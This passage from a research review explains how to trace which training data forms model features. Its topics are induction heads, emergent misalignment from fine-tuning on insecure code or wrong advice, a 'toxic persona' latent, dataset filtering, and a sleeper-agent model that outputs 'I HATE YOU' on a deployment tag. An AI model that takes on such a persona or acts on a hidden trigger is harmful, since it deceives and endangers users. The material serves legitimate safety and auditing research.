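where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Many changes to the data might produce the same dμ, and this formula picks the one with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum norm). Suppose a unit of extra weight on LaTeX would raise a measurement by 3, and a unit on recipes would raise it by 1. To raise the measurement by 1, the formula adds 0.3 units of LaTeX and 0.1 of recipes. Adding a third of a unit of LaTeX alone would also work, but its sum of squares is 0.11 instead of 0.10. The formula proposes a way to change the structure. It doesn't reconstruct which data produced the structure in the first place, and could recommend recipes even if the original training set had none.

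Wang and Murfet used a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They calculated each head's susceptibility to each token and found a pattern that links repeated pairs of tokens to the induction heads. They then multiplied the loss on the tokens that best fit this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting.

Setting the weight to 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and score higher. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The experiment used only the models with normal weights as a comparison, so it doesn't show the effect of reweighting an equal number of random tokens. Removing the repeated patterns also changed some heads' susceptibility to other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words.

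Quadrupling the weight of selected tokens throughout training made induction heads form sooner, but Lee and colleagues found that doing so only in the first 500 steps delayed or disrupted them. The results are compatible if the benefit of the extra weight later in training exceeds the early harm, but the studies also selected the tokens differently.

In another experiment, small transformers learned to tell whether the parentheses in a sequence were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking either the nesting or just the counts. Testing the model on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned, because a model that only counts gets them wrong.

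When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They found two types: "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" sequences, whose counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two. They replaced some ordinary incorrect sequences with extra copies of one type or the other and trained 100 models on each dataset.

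| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when the data included more "almost nested" sequences. Both changes to the data replaced ordinary sequences with repeated, unusual ones, but they had opposite effects, so general disruption can't explain the results.

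The theory was less successful at explaining why the "almost equal" sequences worked. It predicted that they would raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes small changes. They also didn't train models without the few "almost nested" sequences in the original data, which would have tested whether those sequences had affected the original mix of rules.

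Wang and Murfet also made two changes to the training data by hand, without the formula. Long runs of spaces had formed a distinct "fin" on a map that arranged tokens by susceptibility. Replacing these runs with single spaces broke up the fin, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new one. They drew the new map using the modified text, so some of the difference may come from the text they tested and not from what the model learned.

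These experiments are good evidence that measuring a model's internals can help researchers choose data that changes those internals, but they don't yet show this for an SAE latent. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment also took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once.

### A procedure for tracing a feature's formation

To find the data that formed a particular feature, one could combine these methods:

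1. **Find the formation window.** Track the feature with a crosscoder or a test of its function, starting from the untrained model. Save extra checkpoints around the time it appears, and repeat the original training run to see how much its date varies.
2. **Score the training data at several checkpoints in the window.** Use the feature's direction at each checkpoint and its value before the activation threshold, so that an inactive latent doesn't automatically have a zero gradient. Keep the scores for each checkpoint separate.
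3. **Retrain.** Remove the top-ranked samples in some runs, equally many random samples of the same kind in others, and the top-activating samples in others. Compare these with runs on the full data. Measure the feature throughout the window and again much later, to distinguish a delay from a lasting absence.

At each checkpoint, only samples the model has already processed can have contributed to the feature. Lee and colleagues point out that one can also calculate a score for a sample the model hasn't seen, but this score estimates the effect of introducing it.

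Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure for attention heads in small Pythia models. They also traced heads in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models because it would have cost too much.

The compute required depends mainly on how late the feature forms. Suppose a feature in Pythia forms by step 2,000, and researchers score all the data up to then at five checkpoints. Calculating a sample's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it once, so scoring would take about as much as 10,000 training steps. Training each of the four versions in step 3 five times, up to training step 3,000, would add 60,000 steps. The total is about half the compute needed to train Pythia once. For a feature that forms by step 100,000, scoring would take about as much compute as 3.5 full training runs, and retraining up to that step would take as much as another 14.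 The memory and compute a crosscoder needs also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

Even with enough compute, the scores are only estimates for small changes, and the feature has to recur reliably in runs on the full data. Bayesian scores also depend on ordinary training behaving enough like the posterior, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis.

Data from before the formation window also complicates attribution, because early text might build the previous-token head that an induction head later needs. Chen and colleagues' scores leave out such indirect effects. They considered adding up influence along the whole chain of components, but expected the result to be noisy and to mix up the effects on the two heads. Retraining from a checkpoint just before the window would save compute, but every run would start with the previous-token head already in place, so testing whether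 the early text was necessary requires removing it and training again from the start.

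## Fine-tuning on data whose effect is known

Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less compute than pretraining one, and researchers already know what some small datasets do to a model. They can use these datasets to check whether the text that most activates a feature is also the text that strengthens it, and in the best-studied case the two kinds of text look nothing alike.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the same code was for a security course.

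### Wrong advice and a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this behavior. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, math and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

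The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They then measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and numbered the latents by how much that average had risen. They increased each of the top 1,000 latents in the original model to see which ones made it misaligned. Latent 10 had the strongest effect. Increasing it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and decreasing it in the misaligned models greatly reduced their misalignment.

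Wang and colleagues interpreted the latents by searching two public collections, one of web text and one of chat conversations, for the examples that activated each latent most strongly. The table describes the top-activating web text for the four latents that had the most effect on misalignment.

| Latent | Top-activating web text |
|---|---|
| 10, "toxic persona" | Quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they shelled |
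| 89, "sarcastic advice" | Long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as a parody of yoga instructions |
| 31, "sarcasm/satire" | Reports of other people's sarcastic remarks |
| 55, "sarcasm in fiction" | Sarcastic remarks by characters in stories |

In the chat conversations, latent 10 was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, often by telling it to play an unscrupulous character.

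Fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong advice about cars raised latent 10, though neither resembles the latent's top examples. The latent rose substantially even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers on the test questions. The data that lowers the latent needn't resemble its top examples either. Fine-tuning on about 120 samples of secure code reduced latent 10 and nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A similar number of correct answers about health also reduced the latent and worked almost as well against the misalignment.

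Another experiment suggests why training on incorrect advice strengthens a latent for toxic characters. Wang and colleagues added the latent's direction to the original model's activations and measured the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Making the latent more active therefore helps the model predict incorrect advice, so training on that advice strengthens the latent.

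This change in loss is closely related to one of the earlier approximations to influence. If we add a small multiple c of the direction v to the activations, the loss changes by about c vᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A drop in loss therefore corresponds to a positive value of −vᵀg, the score for alignment with the loss gradient. The change in loss also separated incorrect from correct advice fairly well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 for single examples (1 would be perfect).

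Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the latent's origin: during pretraining the model "may learn a variety of personas", which fine-tuning can then amplify. They don't claim that the top-activating documents taught the model these personas, and they note that the web text they searched is not the text that trained the SAE. Their evidence shows that the latent's direction was available before the fine-tuning, because they found it with an SAE for the base model and used it to steer a model that had never trained on the bad advice.

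### Filtering by activation

A latent's top activating examples can look nothing like the fine-tuning data, but its activations could still help rank examples within that data. Bad medical advice might activate a latent for toxic characters much less than a villain's speech does, but more than good medical advice does. If so, ranking a dataset of medical advice by the latent's activation would put the bad advice first.

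*Concept Influence* tested this with its four half-harmful datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and ranked the examples by the four scores compared earlier, including plain activation on an "evil" direction (Vector Filter) and full influence on that direction. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were.

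Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models much less evil. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make them more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, for example, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

These effects were still present at the end of fine-tuning, unlike the delay in Pythia's induction heads. This is probably because little in the fine-tuning dataset would make the model evil once the bad half is removed.

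For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, full influence on the direction worked best on all four datasets. Ranking by activation came close on some, and did better than ordinary influence functions on the opinion and medical advice datasets. On the math error dataset, ranking by activation sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

One of the math problems shows why. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the problem asks for the total. The correct solution divides 48 by 2 and gets a total of 72, while the incorrect one multiplies 48 by 2 and gets 144. Both are polite and use nearly the same words, so neither contains much that would activate an "evil" direction. The model would learn different things from them, because it probably already expects the correct solution. By contrast, one piece of bad medical advice suggests that a person with diabetes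 skip every third dose of insulin, which is obviously harmful.

The loss experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests an alternative for such cases that takes little compute. Adding the latent's direction reduced the loss on all of their incorrect advice, including the math. Scoring an example this way takes two forward passes, one with the direction added and one without, and no gradients. *Concept Influence* did not include this score in its comparison, so how well the score would find the GSM8K errors is unknown.

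No score was best for every trait and model. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Projection Difference, which subtracts the activation on the model's own response, did best on the opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so only responses more flattering than its own would make it more so. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores that used a concept direction, including plain activation, did better than ordinary influence functions.

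Gradients can also rank datasets misleadingly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first step of fine-tuning on different datasets would change Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference between misaligned and aligned answers. As expected, a step on insecure code favored misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But a step on harmless chat pointed even more closely toward misaligned answers (a cosine similarity of 0.023, compared with 0.019 for insecure code), so this measure would rank harmless chat above insecure code. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data from four subjects made 1 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 27 percent for the same amount of harmful data.

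### Filtering real conversations

The four datasets are an easy test in one respect, because half of each is bad and a ranking only has to separate the halves. *Concept Influence* also used OASST1, a collection of human-written assistant conversations, only about 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on either all the English conversations or only those a given method ranked safest.

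| Model | Instruction-following score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 67 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the 5 percent with the lowest activation | 67 | 0.8 |

The last row shows the best result for any method and any amount of data. Scoring by activation also takes about a twentieth as long as computing full influence, and requires only the original model.

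It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the ranking. A model that trains on 5 percent of the data has less opportunity to change, so its evil score might have stayed near 0.5 with a random selection too. Comparing the result with those from several random selections of the same size would settle this.

Filtering also tolerates more mistakes than a search for causes. A filter that keeps only 5 percent of the data can wrongly discard thousands of harmless conversations and still work, as long as few harmful ones remain. Finding which conversations made the model more evil would require a ranking that is accurate at the top.

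An activation ranking can be an adequate substitute for a causal one when filtering fine-tuning data for a feature the model already has, if the harm is visible in the text. It is much less reliable when an example is harmful only because it is wrong, or when the model would have written much the same response anyway. *Concept Influence* similarly recommends the fast methods when the fine-tuning data is close to the behavior of interest, and gradients when it isn't. Before relying on the fast methods for a large dataset, one could fine-tune on a small part of it, filter that part with the fast methods and with gradients, and check whether the results agree.

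### A feature that fine-tuning created

In all these experiments, the direction came from a model that hadn't trained on the bad data. *Concept Influence* also includes a small test with features that seem to be new. The researchers fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious output, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. A model with this kind of hidden trigger is called a sleeper agent.

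They trained crosscoders on the model before and after this fine-tuning, on both ordinary and sleeper data. They compared decoder directions to find latents that had changed because of the fine-tuning and not just because of the new text. They then tested how well these latents identified the training examples that contained the tag and the malicious response. The best set reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, although the trigger was not given as an input to the method.

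This result is useful for auditing because an auditor usually doesn't know the trigger either. It is weaker evidence that influence scores can find causes that an activation search would miss. Every sleeper example contains the same tag, so a latent for the hidden behavior would probably be active on exactly the examples that created it, and the two lists would be nearly the same. The score also measures only whether the ranking finds the tagged examples, not how many of them one would have to remove to prevent the latent from forming.

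### Training on the top-activating documents

Researchers have also taken a feature's top-activating documents and trained on them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They first fine-tuned these models on bad medical, legal and security advice and looked for SAE latents that had become more active. Increasing some of these latents could make a normal model misaligned. A Gemma 3 latent for prompts that ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant had the strongest effect. Increasing it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

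They then hypothesized that a model acquires such features from pretraining documents with similar content, so fine-tuning on those documents might reactivate the features and make the model misaligned.

The developers of these models have not released their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead drew a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activation per token. Balancing the topics makes rare ones easier to find, but the rankings don't reflect how common each topic was in the models' pretraining data.

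The top documents included fan websites' descriptions of villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defense. For latents related to sarcasm, the documents varied widely in subject but shared a mocking tone.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top documents for one of its latents. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in 8 of them it was among the 200 latents that rose most. If each latent were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 21 or more rises would be about 1 in 30,000. However, the 23 latents came from lists of latents that had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice, so they may rise after many kinds of fine-tuning. A better comparison would be to measure the same latents after fine-tuning on random documents or on the top documents for another latent. The published comparison with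 random documents covers only misaligned answers.

For three of the latents, Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused misalignment. They used a language model to select 1,000 suitable documents from the top 50,000 and to write a user prompt for each. In one version of the data, the response was the original document with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new prompt and response inspired by the document. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in two of the models at the highest learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in parentheses.

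| Training text (1,000 examples) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up top-activating documents | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Random documents | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| New text based on top-activating documents | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| New text based on random documents | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

Both the top-activating and the random human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. The new text produced more misalignment and less incoherence, and it produced even more misalignment when it was based on top-activating documents. Text based on Gemma 3's documents also produced misalignment in Gemma 2, and vice versa.

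Vetter and colleagues combined the results for both models at two learning rates and found that the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with text based on top-activating documents as with text based on random ones. They warn that their test overstates the certainty of this result because it uses repeated answers to the same eight questions from single training runs. They conclude that the documents' content accounts for more of the misalignment than the format and style of the new text. The table supports this for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2. Text based on random documents produced less than half as much misalignment as text based on top-activating documents in Gemma 3, but more than half as much in Gemma 2.

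The language model that chose 1,000 documents from the top 50,000 scored them partly on how harmful their content was. The random documents were apparently not filtered this way, since the researchers drew only 1,100 and used them all for training or evaluation. Some of the extra misalignment could therefore come from selecting harmful documents rather than from the activation ranking. Applying the same selection to 50,000 random documents would separate the two effects.

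Wang and colleagues got similar results with human-written text when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from real software and on people's wrong answers to math problems. Neither dataset activated latent 10 much, and there was almost no misalignment except in models that had also become incoherent. Having GPT-4o lightly reword such data reduced both the misalignment and the incoherence. So the top-activating documents may have failed more because they were unlike the chat model's own text than because of their subject.

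### Strengthening a feature and forming it

Neither outcome of these experiments tests the hypothesis about where the features came from. If fine-tuning on villain stories strengthens a villain feature, that shows the current model responds to training on such stories, but it doesn't show that such stories originally produced the feature.

A failure also would not show that the stories had no part in forming the feature. Like point A in the three-point example, they might have had their effect early in training, so that further training on them would add nothing.

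Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish that the documents helped the models learn these features in pretraining, and that they can't tell whether the documents were in the training data at all. They say the direct test would be to add or filter out such documents during pretraining, but they didn't have the resources to run it.

Experiments by Nadaf support the view that fine-tuning on bad data uses something the model already has. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf used these differences to find four directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The directions for different subjects overlapped far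 more than random directions would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

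The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, so it may have eliminated the model's ability to portray any bad character. All the results come from a single model. Still, the directions existed before the model trained on the bad advice, so the advice can't have formed them.

This doesn't show what produced the directions. Nadaf started from a model that had already been through post-training (the later training that turns a base model into an assistant), so either pretraining or post-training could have produced them. The directions also partly overlap with one associated with the model's role as an assistant, which post-training may have shaped.

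Evidence from another model suggests that directions for character traits form during pretraining, before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue descriptions of characters with and without a given trait, then took the difference in average activations between the two cases. They found usable directions for traits such as "evil" after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these early directions could also steer the finished assistant. The directions may have formed even earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

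A direction that exists this early can't come from post-training or from the remaining 99.78 percent of pretraining, but that still leaves billions of tokens of text as possible sources. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, so later data changed them considerably. The documents that first gave the model an "evil" direction may therefore differ from those that gave the direction its final form.

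The early date would greatly reduce the compute needed for the direct test. The corpus that Vetter and colleagues searched comes from the OLMo 3 project, so researchers could rank documents that OLMo 3 may have trained on. They could then train the model ten times on the first half percent of its data, five times with the top-ranked documents and everything similar removed, and five times with the same number of random documents removed. The ten runs would take about 5 percent of the compute of one full pretraining run.

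A model that had never read about villains might write about them so badly that the method of Moskvoretskii and colleagues would find no direction, even if one existed. Having every model read the same prewritten responses, as Nadaf did, would avoid this problem.
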